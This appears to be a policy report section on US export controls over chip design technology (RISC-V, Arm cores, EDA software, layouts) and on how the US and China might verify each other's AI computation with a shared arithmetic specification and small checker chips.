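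The controls look weakest on ordinary deep-ultraviolet equipment. Chinese factories bought large amounts of it before each new restriction and used it to make more advanced chips than its suppliers had intended. The restrictions also created a protected market for Chinese equipment makers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to use domestic equipment for at least half of each new production line. Many of those factories would once have preferred American tools, so the suppliers on which US controls depend may have less influence over the next generation of Chinese factories than over this one.

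## Export controls on instruction sets, licensed designs and design software

Chipmaking machines have to be shipped across borders, but almost everything a chip designer needs, including instruction-set manuals, circuit descriptions and design software, can be sent as files that customs officers never see. Export controls on these items work best when the owner has kept the information secret and the user has to keep going back to the supplier.

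| What the designer receives | Usual position under the EAR | What a supplier or government can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Not subject to the EAR | Almost nothing |
| Unpublished extension | Depends on the contents and the recipient | The documents, until someone publishes them |
| Licensed core | Controlled if the core is fast enough | The circuit description, fixes and later cores |
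| Finished layout | Controlled for AI chips | The foundry that the layout fits |
| EDA software | Depends on the tool, the user and the chip | Licence keys, updates and support |
| Engineering help | Partly controlled | Little, once an engineer knows the method |

The items in the table get easier to control from the top row down to EDA software, which customers rent for a fixed term. Engineering help is an exception because nobody can take back what a person has learned.

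### Published specifications

BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the US export regulations, excludes information such as published material, the results of fundamental research, patents, material taught in university catalogue courses, and "non-proprietary system descriptions". An American can send such information without an export licence from BIS, even to Huawei.

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets the test for publication. Unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Release through a public website, an open conference, a library or a subscription that anyone may buy is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that its author sends to journal reviewers in the hope of publication. Its two exceptions concern encryption software and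 files for making guns.

The RISC-V manual easily passes this test. Nvidia's PTX manual and Arm's architecture manual probably do too, because anyone can download them and copyrighted material can qualify, as library books and journals do. But the exclusion gives no right to build anything, so Nvidia's patents could still stop a Chinese company from making a chip that runs PTX.

The exclusion applies to designs as well as manuals. If a university posts the full circuit description of a RISC-V core online, the EAR does not cover it. Read literally, the rule would even let Nvidia publish the design of an advanced GPU, although chips made from the design would still be controlled. Nvidia keeps its designs secret for commercial reasons.

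### Drafts and unpublished extensions

A specification isn't public while a committee is still debating it. An American engineer who explained a draft to a Huawei engineer could therefore be exporting technology to a company on the Entity List.

Within a week of listing Huawei in May 2019, BIS issued a temporary permission for work on 5G standards, and it followed with a longer-lasting rule in June 2020. BIS reported in the Federal Register (2024) that despite these measures, American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because other listed companies also took part, and the bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. BIS extended the permission to many more listed companies in 2022, but more than 400 companies added since June 2020 were listed under provisions that the permission didn't cover.

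In July 2024 BIS removed qualifying standards work from the EAR. It concluded that the security threat from giving up American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed companies. BIS relied partly on comments from companies that wanted looser rules, but it was also admitting that its own controls had backfired, which agencies seldom do without good evidence.

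The exclusion has two conditions:

1. The standard is already published, or the participants intend to publish it.
2. The technology is designated EAR99 (meaning that it has no entry on the control list), is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belongs to a few named categories for cryptography and spacecraft.

Technology for making an advanced AI chip does not meet the second condition. Suppose an American engineer proposes a matrix instruction to a RISC-V task group that Huawei attends. She can probably explain what the instruction computes, how it rounds and which code selects it. But her employer needs a licence if she also shares the circuit description of its accelerator to show the idea is practical, and the accelerator is powerful enough to fall under 3A090.

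The control list generally covers technology only if it is "required" for a product to reach the controlled performance. The meaning of an instruction is unlikely to meet that test, but a method that gives the chip its speed might. Explaining how to supply a matrix unit with data fast enough is one of the harder cases.

A company can also add private instructions and leave their manual unpublished, in which case neither exclusion applies. A manual for a small control processor will usually be EAR99 and can go to most Chinese companies, though not to Huawei. Sending design notes for a powerful accelerator to any company in China requires a licence. Such secrecy tends not to last, because programmers need the manual and outsiders can test the chip. Researchers have worked out much of the unpublished arithmetic in Nvidia's matrix units by testing the chips.

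### The dispute over RISC-V

RISC-V is the hardest case for export control because the specification is public, anyone may use it, and American and Chinese companies write it together. *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts more than 4,600 RISC-V members in 70 countries in 2025, up from 236 in 2019. Twelve of the 24 premier members were based in China and nine in the United States. Google, Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei all had seats on the technical steering committee.

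The association decided in late 2019 to move from Delaware to Switzerland. It said it wanted universities, governments and companies outside the United States to be sure of access. CSIS also attributes the move to fear of breaching US sanctions on Huawei and other Chinese members. US export law applies to the technology and the people who release it, so the EAR still binds American members in Swiss meetings. But Washington can no longer give orders to the association itself, for example about whom to admit or what to publish.

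In October 2023 Reuters reported that several members of Congress from both parties wanted the Biden administration to act on RISC-V. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, proposed requiring Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on the technology. The following month, eighteen lawmakers wrote to the administration to ask how it would stop China from dominating RISC-V. In April 2024 the Commerce Department replied that it was reviewing the risks and whether it had the authority to address them. It added that it would have to avoid harming American companies in international groups working on RISC-V.

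Commerce does not appear to have published a conclusion. In August 2026, Part 734 had no special rule for RISC-V, and BIS had last amended the part's section on standards in October 2024. Morrison Foerster lists no restriction on instruction sets among the changes in the November 2026 rule. At the start of December 2026, Americans could therefore work on the public RISC-V specification with Chinese companies under the same rules as for any other standard.

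#### The case for restricting American participation

Supporters of restrictions on RISC-V argue that older instruction sets give the United States and Britain leverage over China. A Chinese company needs permission from an American or British owner to make x86 or Arm processors, and a government can tell that owner to refuse. RISC-V requires no such permission, so every design that moves to it weakens this leverage. The Chinese government seems to see the same advantage. It has encouraged designers to use RISC-V and, according to reports in March 2025, planned national guidance to promote RISC-V chips.

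Besides the text of the manual, American engineers contribute compilers, operating-system support and tests, which are expensive to produce and which Chinese companies get free. Members of RISE, a project founded in 2023 to improve RISC-V software, include Google, Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Supporters of restrictions point out that open-source software helped ByteDance and Tencent become very large companies, and they expect open chip standards to do the same for Chinese hardware makers. Serge Leef, who managed chip programmes at the US defence research agency DARPA, thought it likely that RISC-V would save China "20 years of engineering".

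Leef's figure is hard to defend if it refers to the specification alone. A manual that defines an add instruction doesn't help anyone build a fast processor, and the GhostWrite flaw in T-Head's C910 shows that a company can have the full specification and still get an instruction badly wrong. The argument is much stronger for software, because a new instruction set is nearly useless until programs run on it, and sharing the software work with American companies could save a Chinese designer years. This sharing would be very difficult to restrict, though, because most of the software is published too.

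#### The case for staying

CSIS and other opponents of restrictions argue that withdrawal from RISC-V development would affect only the American side. The existing specification would stay online under a licence that nobody can revoke, and Chinese members could continue to develop it. American companies would lose their votes on new instructions but would often still have to use them, because customers and suppliers elsewhere would have adopted them. Otherwise, they might pay for proprietary licences or support both an American version and an international one. Some start-ups might leave the United States to keep working on RISC-V.

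Opponents also say that members give away little of value, because companies compete on the circuits they build and can write a standard without disclosing them. If Nvidia could no longer influence or use the standard, it would have to replace a part that it uses in nearly everything it sells. It expected to ship about a billion RISC-V cores in 2024. CSIS overstates Nvidia's reliance on RISC-V when it says that the company's CUDA cores depend on it. The RISC-V cores in an Nvidia GPU manage the chip, while the CUDA cores do the arithmetic and run Nvidia's own instructions.

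The experience with Huawei and 5G is the best evidence for this side because it comes from a real restriction. It is less clear how much an American vote in RISC-V International matters, since half of the premier members are in China and American companies can already lose an argument about a new instruction. They are more likely to have influence through the quality of their proposals and software, and a ban would remove that influence too.

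On balance, a ban on participation seems unwise because it would certainly give up influence, while the delay to China would be small for the specification and uncertain for the software. Supporters and opponents also tend to overlook a narrower option in existing law. BIS can punish a company that uses a RISC-V meeting as cover for handing over a controlled design, because the standards exclusion does not cover technology for advanced AI chips. The issue is not urgent for consumer processors, since CSIS expects RISC-V to need at least ten years to compete with x86 and Arm in mainstream consumer electronics.

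### Licensed cores and Arm

A licensed core is easier to control because the owner has to send each customer a confidential circuit description. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not license its fastest data-centre cores, the Neoverse V series, to Chinese customers such as Alibaba. Arm had concluded that the US and British governments would refuse export licences. Chinese companies could still license many of its slower cores.

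Both governments took their performance limits from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on lists of sensitive goods but apply them through their own laws. The newspaper did not identify the entry, but it is most likely 3E002, which covers technology for processor cores that can do many calculations at once. In its 2023 prospectus, Arm confirmed that some Neoverse processors met or exceeded the American and British limits and needed export licences for China.

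US law applied to Arm, a British company, partly because its team in Austin, Texas, designed much of its fastest technology. The de minimis rule also applies to foreign technology mixed with controlled American technology, but a company must file a report with BIS before relying on being below the limit.

Export controls can apply differently to an instruction set and to the cores that implement it, as an earlier case involving Arm and Huawei shows. When the US listed Huawei in May 2019, Arm told its staff to suspend work with the company because Arm's designs contained American technology. By October, Arm had decided that version 8 of its architecture and the next version were of British origin, and said it could keep supplying them to Huawei. Huawei already had a licence to design its own cores, so it needed the architecture specification more than Arm's core designs, and the specification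 was much less subject to US law.

The restriction on the fastest Neoverse cores still appears to be in place, but Chinese companies depend on them less than in 2022. Alibaba's research arm announced a new generation of its own RISC-V processors in February 2025, and Huawei designs its own Arm-compatible server cores. These cores may not match Arm's best, and Alibaba would probably have preferred to license the Neoverse V series if it could. Being refused a license gave Alibaba, one of the largest customers in China, a reason to invest in an instruction set that no foreign owner can withhold.

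### Finished layouts

The foreign direct product rule can reach a layout that no American helped to draw. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an accelerator above the 3A090 limits with software from Synopsys. The steps in Part 734 are as follows:

1. Ordinary EDA software belongs to control-list entry 3D991, which is one of the entries named in the rule.
2. The layout is a direct product of that software.
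3. The layout is also technology for producing a 3A090 chip.
4. A company headquartered in China developed it, for the production of a mask or a wafer.

The layout file is therefore subject to the EAR, and the company needs a US licence to send it from Shanghai to a foundry in Taiwan. BIS is unlikely to intercept the file. The foundry is a better place to enforce the rule, because it uses American equipment and must check who designed each chip.

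A stolen layout is also less useful than a stolen circuit description (RTL), because the layout fits only one foundry's process. A government that wants to stop a rival from copying a chip should therefore worry more about RTL files than about layouts, even though layouts take more work to produce.

The November 2026 rule also affects design work in Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster reports that the new licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries covers software and technology related to advanced chips, as well as the chips. A German accelerator company that sent controlled design files from California to its own engineers in Singapore would probably need a licence. An American company that sent them to its subsidiary there could use the exclusion for US-headquartered recipients, subject to reporting requirements.

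### Controls on EDA software

EDA software is the easiest item in this group to control. Three companies supply most of it, and customers usually buy fixed-term licences enforced by electronic keys. They also need regular updates and support from the supplier, especially when a foundry introduces a new process. Since 2 December 2024, the EAR have applied the same licence requirements to a software key as to the program it unlocks (Federal Register, 2024).

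#### Software for gate-all-around transistors

BIS announced its first control aimed at advanced EDA software in August 2022, and it took effect that October. It covers software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs) that either turns a circuit description into a layout or optimises the chip's power or timing. In a GAAFET, the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel on all sides, which reduces leakage when the transistor is very small. The gate in the older FinFET design covers only three sides. Wassenaar Arrangement members had agreed on the same control in 2021.

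The control had little immediate effect because few companies were designing GAAFET chips in 2022. By 2026, TSMC, Samsung and Intel were all making them on their newest processes. A Chinese phone company that designed a 3-nanometre processor with American software would need a licence to do the same at 2 nanometres. The control doesn't cover the tools needed for a chip like Nvidia's Rubin, which is made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, because that process still uses FinFETs.

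A separate restriction depends on where the chip will be made. According to BIS's announcement of its December 2024 rule, design software is controlled when the supplier knows that the customer will use it for an advanced chip to be manufactured in Macau or a D:5 country. This covers FinFET designs too. A Chinese company may therefore be able to use Synopsys's tools for a phone chip that TSMC will make, but need a licence to use them for a similar chip made by SMIC. The supplier often has to rely on the customer to say which foundry will make the chip, although the foundry's design kit provides a clue.

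#### The letters of May 2025

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to individual companies, without publishing a rule first. In late May 2025 it sent such letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Cadence disclosed that it needed a licence to supply ordinary EDA software and related technology if any party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. The requirement covered tools for old manufacturing processes as well as new ones. Synopsys told its staff to stop sales and services in China and withdrew its financial forecasts. China accounted for roughly 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's.

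The US government withdrew the letters on 2 July, after reaching a deal with China that also covered Chinese rare earth exports. The timing suggests that Washington used the restriction at least partly as a bargaining tool, as Beijing did with rare earths.

The episode lasted less than six weeks, too short a time to measure how a long ban would affect Chinese chip design. Companies with valid license keys could presumably keep using the software they had installed, and a large chip takes a year or more to design. In a longer ban, their keys would expire and they would miss updates for new processes. Pirated copies would help with old designs but would come without support from the supplier or the foundry. A long ban would therefore probably hurt Chinese designers a great deal, but the threat of one has already given them a reason to buy local tools they might otherwise have rejected.

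Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight describe no new control on EDA software among the November 2026 changes. At the start of December 2026, the main limits applied to GAAFET tools, advanced chips to be made in China, and listed or military customers.

#### The Cadence case

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls, and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Its customer was China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which BIS had put on the Entity List in February 2015 because its supercomputers were believed to support nuclear weapons work. According to the US Justice Department, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary supplied the university at least 56 times after the listing, through an alias, the Central South CAD Center. They also transferred tools to Phytium, a chip designer closely linked to the university.

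Some employees in China knew who the customer was. One told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. The conspiracy lasted until 2021, six years after the listing, and the plea came four years later.

The case is evidence that violating the controls carries real penalties, and that the controls can fail for years when a supplier's staff help to hide the buyer. Suppliers can easily stop providing software to a known company, but it is harder for them to find out who is using an account under a false name. EDA suppliers have more information about their users than most exporters do, because they issue the license keys and answer customers' technical questions.

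#### Chinese substitutes

Chinese EDA companies are strongest in particular types of design. Empyrean, the best known, has long sold tools for analogue circuits and display panels. In March 2023 Huawei said it and its partners had developed EDA tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above, which would cover many industrial and consumer products. Outsiders have not been able to confirm how complete those tools are. The US added Empyrean to the Entity List in December 2024. The listing limits the company's access to American technology but gives Chinese customers no reason to avoid its tools.

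The largest gap is in software that places and routes billions of transistors on the newest processes. Its developers need a foundry's cooperation, which Chinese suppliers can get from SMIC. Their tools could therefore become good enough for the chips China can manufacture well before they are useful for a 2-nanometre design at TSMC. That may be enough for Huawei, which has been cut off from American EDA suppliers since 2019 and probably has most of its accelerators made at SMIC.

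### Engineering help

Under Part 734, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing someone a design or explaining it aloud can count as a release. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program, so a Chinese engineer in California could run an EDA tool without an export taking place but might not be allowed to read its source code.

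The licence requirements in BIS's 2023 rule on AI chips did not apply when companies released controlled technology to their foreign employees. American companies had argued that they depended on foreign engineers, many of whom come from China. This exception did not let the engineers take design files back to their home countries.

The rule against Americans supporting advanced chip production in China leaves another gap. It is aimed mainly at factories, so an American engineer who joins a Chinese company that only designs chips is much less likely to break it than one who helps SMIC run a production line. A licence may still be needed if the engineer brings controlled technology from a previous employer.

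Experienced engineers may be worth more than design files, as the price Nvidia paid for Groq's engineers and technology suggested. Taiwan tries to protect engineers' knowledge more directly than the United States does. It limits recruitment by Chinese chip companies, and in March 2025 its investigators said they were investigating 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, on suspicion of illegally hiring Taiwanese engineers. Some had allegedly hidden the Chinese ownership of their Taiwan offices.

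## Whether two rival states could build to one specification

Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China agree on a public, exact specification for AI arithmetic, so that each can rerun samples of the other's AI work on chips it made itself. No such agreement exists, and the dates and quantities are assumptions except where a named source gives them.

The hypothetical specification defines one matrix instruction for 16-bit inputs. The instruction adds sixteen products and the accumulator in a window of fixed width, discards the excess bits, and passes the total to the next block in a set order. Both states promise to include this instruction in their next production accelerators and to use it for all declared work.

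| Step | Technically possible? | Lawful under US rules in early December 2026? | Does each side stay independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the specification | Yes | Yes | They share the text by necessity |
| Share a reference model and tests | Yes | Yes, if public | Only if each also writes its own |
| Design the accelerators | Yes, by about 2029 | Yes for US firms; American help for a Chinese design needs a licence | Mostly, apart from design software |
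| Make the accelerators | Yes, but few in China | Doubtful for China's | Yes, if China avoids foreign dies and memory |
| Make small checking chips | Yes | Mostly yes | Yes |
| Exchange results | Yes | Mostly yes | Yes, if each commits before seeing the other's |
| Put a machine in the other's data centre | Only parts of the system exist | Probably needs licences or new exemptions | Only if seals and guards hold |

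### Agreeing on the text and the reference model

The document would be short, but negotiating it could take a long time, because the side whose arithmetic is adopted avoids a redesign. The rule in this example is close to what Nvidia's H100 and B200 already do, so Nvidia would have little to change, while Huawei would probably have to redesign its matrix unit. China might prefer a rule that inconveniences both sides equally. Every contributor would also have to promise not to enforce patents that a conforming chip needs.

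RISC-V International is an obvious place to develop a shared specification, because it is based in Switzerland and has members from both countries. CSIS credits it with 68 new specifications since it moved there from Delaware, and quotes a US chip designer who called adding an instruction "relatively straightforward". The designer was describing ordinary commercial proposals, though, and an instruction on which an arms-control agreement depended would be much harder to add.

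US export rules exempt published specifications and most standards work, so American and Chinese engineers could write the text and a public reference model together. They could not share test cases that reveal the confidential design of an American accelerator. Each side should also independently write its own reference model from the text, run both models on the same random inputs, and publish every disagreement. This would expose ambiguities in the text before anyone paid for chip masks, but would not catch a mistake that both teams made.

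### When the first chips could arrive

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, the 970 in late 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to the Russian trade-press article *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026). If the two states finished the text at the end of 2027, the 970's design would probably be too far along to change, so the 980 is the first realistic candidate. Nvidia could face a similar delay because its next generation after Rubin is due in 2028.

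Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate a similar wait in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not verify rules for data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan, however, relies on narrow-purpose verification hardware and does not require accelerators that calculate in the same way.

Until conforming chips exist, checking the other side's work would be much easier for the United States than for China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that chips designed in the United States will supply about 65% of the computing power available to China in 2027. American inspectors can buy most of those chip models and repeat the work on identical hardware, but Chinese inspectors cannot freely buy the chips that run leading American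 AI models. A common specification would therefore help China check the United States more than it would help the United States check China, which gives Beijing a reason to want one and Washington a reason to ask for something in return.

Export controls would help here by keeping the design teams apart. An American engineer would need a licence to help Huawei debug an accelerator's circuits, but comparing the two states' chips is more useful if she never sees those circuits.

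### What Chinese factories can make

SMIC makes the Ascend 950's processor dies on a process called N+3. Epoch AI puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. The Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, does about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as the H100. Huawei also shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks this is because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more now that Huawei has to rely on SMIC rather than TSMC.

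Memory is the tighter limit. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to Chinese chip designers, but in tests the samples performed more like the older HBM3. Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's output works, compared with about 70% at SK hynix.

Huawei says that both versions of the Ascend 950 use HBM of its own design. Epoch AI doubts this for the slower version, the 950PR. A purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM, which suggests it is more like the cheaper memory used in phones. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) describes a newer Huawei design that bonds whole memory wafers together instead of running vertical connections through them. Few details are public, and the method could lower yields because the wafers must line up very precisely.

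Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with the slower memory;
- 430,000 older Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM;
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

About a third of these chips therefore probably contain memory from Nvidia's suppliers, so China should not use them as an independent check on Nvidia's chips.

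Other estimates vary a good deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed a very high number of Huawei chips. The Institute for Progress compared Chinese production with that of the whole United States. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites its range for Huawei, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, against 6.89 million for the United States. For wafers, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) repeats figures Nikkei got from unnamed sources, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts production at SMIC alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power twice, once by counting chips and once by counting workloads.

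| Quantity | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei accelerators made in 2026 | 1.5 million (Epoch AI) | 2 million (CFR) |
| New computing power in 2026 | 1–2% of US production (Institute for Progress) | Just under 4% of Nvidia's (Epoch AI, for Huawei) |
| Monthly wafers at about 7 nanometres and below | Under 20,000 (TrendForce) | 60,000 (SemiAnalysis) |
| All computing power available to China, in H100s | 2.7–2.8 million (ChinaTalk) | 4.6 million (Institute for Progress) |

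The wafer estimates differ threefold, but memory runs out first on either one. SemiAnalysis calculates that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. Other Chinese designers compete for the same supplies. Cambricon needs both SMIC's production lines and scarce HBM to meet its target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, admits that the company cannot meet demand even within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

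Chinese companies also run large models on Ascend more readily than they train them there. *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek has made its models run much faster on the 950DT but still trains large ones on Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, an earlier attempt to train DeepSeek's R2 model on Ascend failed even though Huawei sent its own engineers. Training a large model on Ascend is possible, since Huawei announced in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. But replaying someone else's training run exactly demands more of the software than training one's own model.

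US law complicates Chinese production. BIS has said that Huawei probably made its Ascend chips in breach of US rules, and the same objection would apply to a new Ascend made with American software or equipment. Washington would then be relying on a chip that its own regulator considers unlawful. Washington could license a limited number of conforming chips, but these could also be used to train models.

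### How much capacity checking needs

These shortages would barely affect a scheme that checks samples of finished models at work. Take Cankaya's modest case of 3,200 requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, so leaving aside the attention calculations, a day's sample needs

2 × 10¹¹ × 6,000 × 3,200 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

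If an Ascend 950DT peaks at 5 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, half its 8-bit rate, and averages 30% of that peak, one chip has enough arithmetic capacity to finish the sample in about seven hours. The verifier needs more chips to hold the model, because a trillion parameters in a 16-bit format take up 2 terabytes, which requires at least fourteen chips with 144 gigabytes each.

Training is far more demanding. To repeat a whole run of 10²⁶ operations within 100 days, China would need about 77,000 of these chips, a third of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026. Repeating a random 1% of the run would take about 770. China could spare that many, although companies short of chips would resent it.

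### A small checker on an older process

A chip that only checks can be much simpler. Suppose each state builds one on a 40-nanometre process, with 256 arithmetic units that each do one multiplication and one addition per tick of a 500-megahertz clock. The chip would do 2.56 × 10¹¹ operations a second, about one two-thousandth of the Ascend's assumed peak speed.

At that speed, one request of 6,000 tokens takes at least 78 minutes, and about 174 chips could keep up with the daily sample. If the program processes all the tokens together while still adding numbers in the recorded order, it needs to read the 2 terabytes of parameters only once per request. Over 78 minutes, that is less than half a gigabyte a second, which ordinary storage can deliver, so the chip needs no HBM.

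The checker could have even less work to do if faster machines first narrowed a dispute to a single matrix multiplication. It would take about five seconds to multiply the values for 6,000 tokens by a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix. But it would be far too slow to repeat training, since 1% of the 10²⁶-operation run would take one such chip more than 120,000 years.

Chinese foundries have made 40-nanometre chips for years. The checker's TPP is about 4, far below every threshold for controlled AI chips, and its process is too old to fall under the presumption that foundries must apply to advanced processes. Chips are also easier to inspect at 40 nanometres than at smaller sizes. Puschner's team missed altered circuits only on its 28-nanometre chip.

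A slow checker might make the common instruction unnecessary. It could implement both the H100's and the Ascend's rules for adding products, if Nvidia and Huawei published them in full. Neither company would then have to change its production chips, and the two states would not have to wait until 2029.

### Exchanging results

In the first exchange, both sides run a model with public weights, such as one of DeepSeek's, on the same prompts, so neither has to reveal any secrets. Each side commits to hashes of its run's internal values before it sees the other side's hashes, so that neither can copy. If the hashes differ, the engineers search for the first operation at which the two runs diverge. They would probably find many software errors this way, and it is better to find them in a rehearsal than after one government has accused the other of cheating.

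US law now restricts such exchanges less than it did. Holland & Knight confirms that BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of advanced models. General US restrictions on military and weapons-related users still apply, and China limits sending important data abroad. For the most valuable models, commercial secrecy would matter more than either country's law, because no company would give such a model's weights to a rival state.

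### A checking machine in the other side's data centre

China could therefore check a secret American model only where its owner keeps it, so the Chinese machine would have to be sent there. If the machine contained an Ascend chip, the American operator that housed and powered it might be "using" the chip in the sense meant by BIS's warning. Sending the machine back to China for examination would be an export from the United States, which needs a licence if the machine exceeds the limits for AI chips. Sending an American accelerator to a Chinese data centre also needs a licence.

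US export law already has a licence exception, called GOV, that covers certain equipment for the international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites, and for US government agencies working abroad. The part for US agencies might cover an accelerator that American officials owned and operated in China, but no exception mentions AI verification. The two governments would be wise to include an exception for it in their agreement. The small checker would avoid most of these problems, as long as its maker was not on the Entity List.

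Harack and colleagues suggest a mutually verified data centre, which both states inspect and which runs computations without revealing their contents. It could be in a third country. Giving Chinese inspectors the use of 50 H100s there would amount to about 0.8 million TPP, far below the 12 million at which the November rule begins to apply. But the owner of a secret model would have to send its weights to the data centre, and might well prefer to let a sealed machine into its own building instead.

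The host of a foreign machine would have months to tamper with it. Amodo describes an early test of this kind of risk, in which the start-up Lucid Computing has equipped racks of H100 servers with verification mechanisms for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. A hostile state would have more money and time, so a mechanism that withstands this team's attacks could still fail in a rival's data centre.

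### Whether export controls help verification

Because a narrow supply chain is easier to watch than a wide one, the notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of advanced AI, propose monitoring the production of HBM and processor dies, packaging, and key inputs such as EUV machines. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and matrix units. Members of the treaty could sell chips to one another but not to outsiders, which would give states a reason to join. The notes advise more caution about selling chipmaking equipment, because a country could build up its factories as a member and then leave.

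Today's export controls on chipmaking equipment help preserve the concentration of advanced chip production that the treaty argument depends on. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Until it does, inspectors would have only a few advanced Chinese production lines to watch.

Controls on finished chips have had a less helpful effect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s was smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Owners of smuggled chips have a strong reason to hide them from inspectors, so a treaty might have to begin with an amnesty to get an honest inventory. Huawei may be refusing to name its memory supplier for a similar reason, since the US could sanction that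 supplier next.

Critics of the controls point to China's response. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers make their models more efficient and grey markets grow faster than enforcement. The newsletter AI Central says Washington's reversals taught Chinese planners that access to American chips could disappear at any time. Xu uses the same point to sell Chinese accelerators, saying they are weaker than imported ones but their delivery is guaranteed. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whatever the United States does.

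These critics' evidence supports only part of the claim that export controls hinder treaty verification, which is not their subject. Controls have pushed more Chinese work onto chips whose arithmetic no outsider has fully described, which makes it harder for American inspectors to replay that work exactly. But the controls are also giving China accelerators and memory that depend less on Nvidia's suppliers, which a state needs if it wants to trust only its own machines. If the United States had sold China all the Nvidia chips it wanted, each side could have repeated the other's work on identical hardware, but China would have had to trust an American chip to do it.

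China still seems to have a reason to cooperate. DeepSeek still trains on Nvidia chips, Chinese buyers still rent them abroad, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories choose them when they can get them. Washington could therefore offer chips in return for inspections, though the offer will lose value as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, counting only Huawei's domestic supply. The first accelerators built to a common specification would not be ready by then, so an agreement that traded chips for inspections would have to start with emulators or small checkers.
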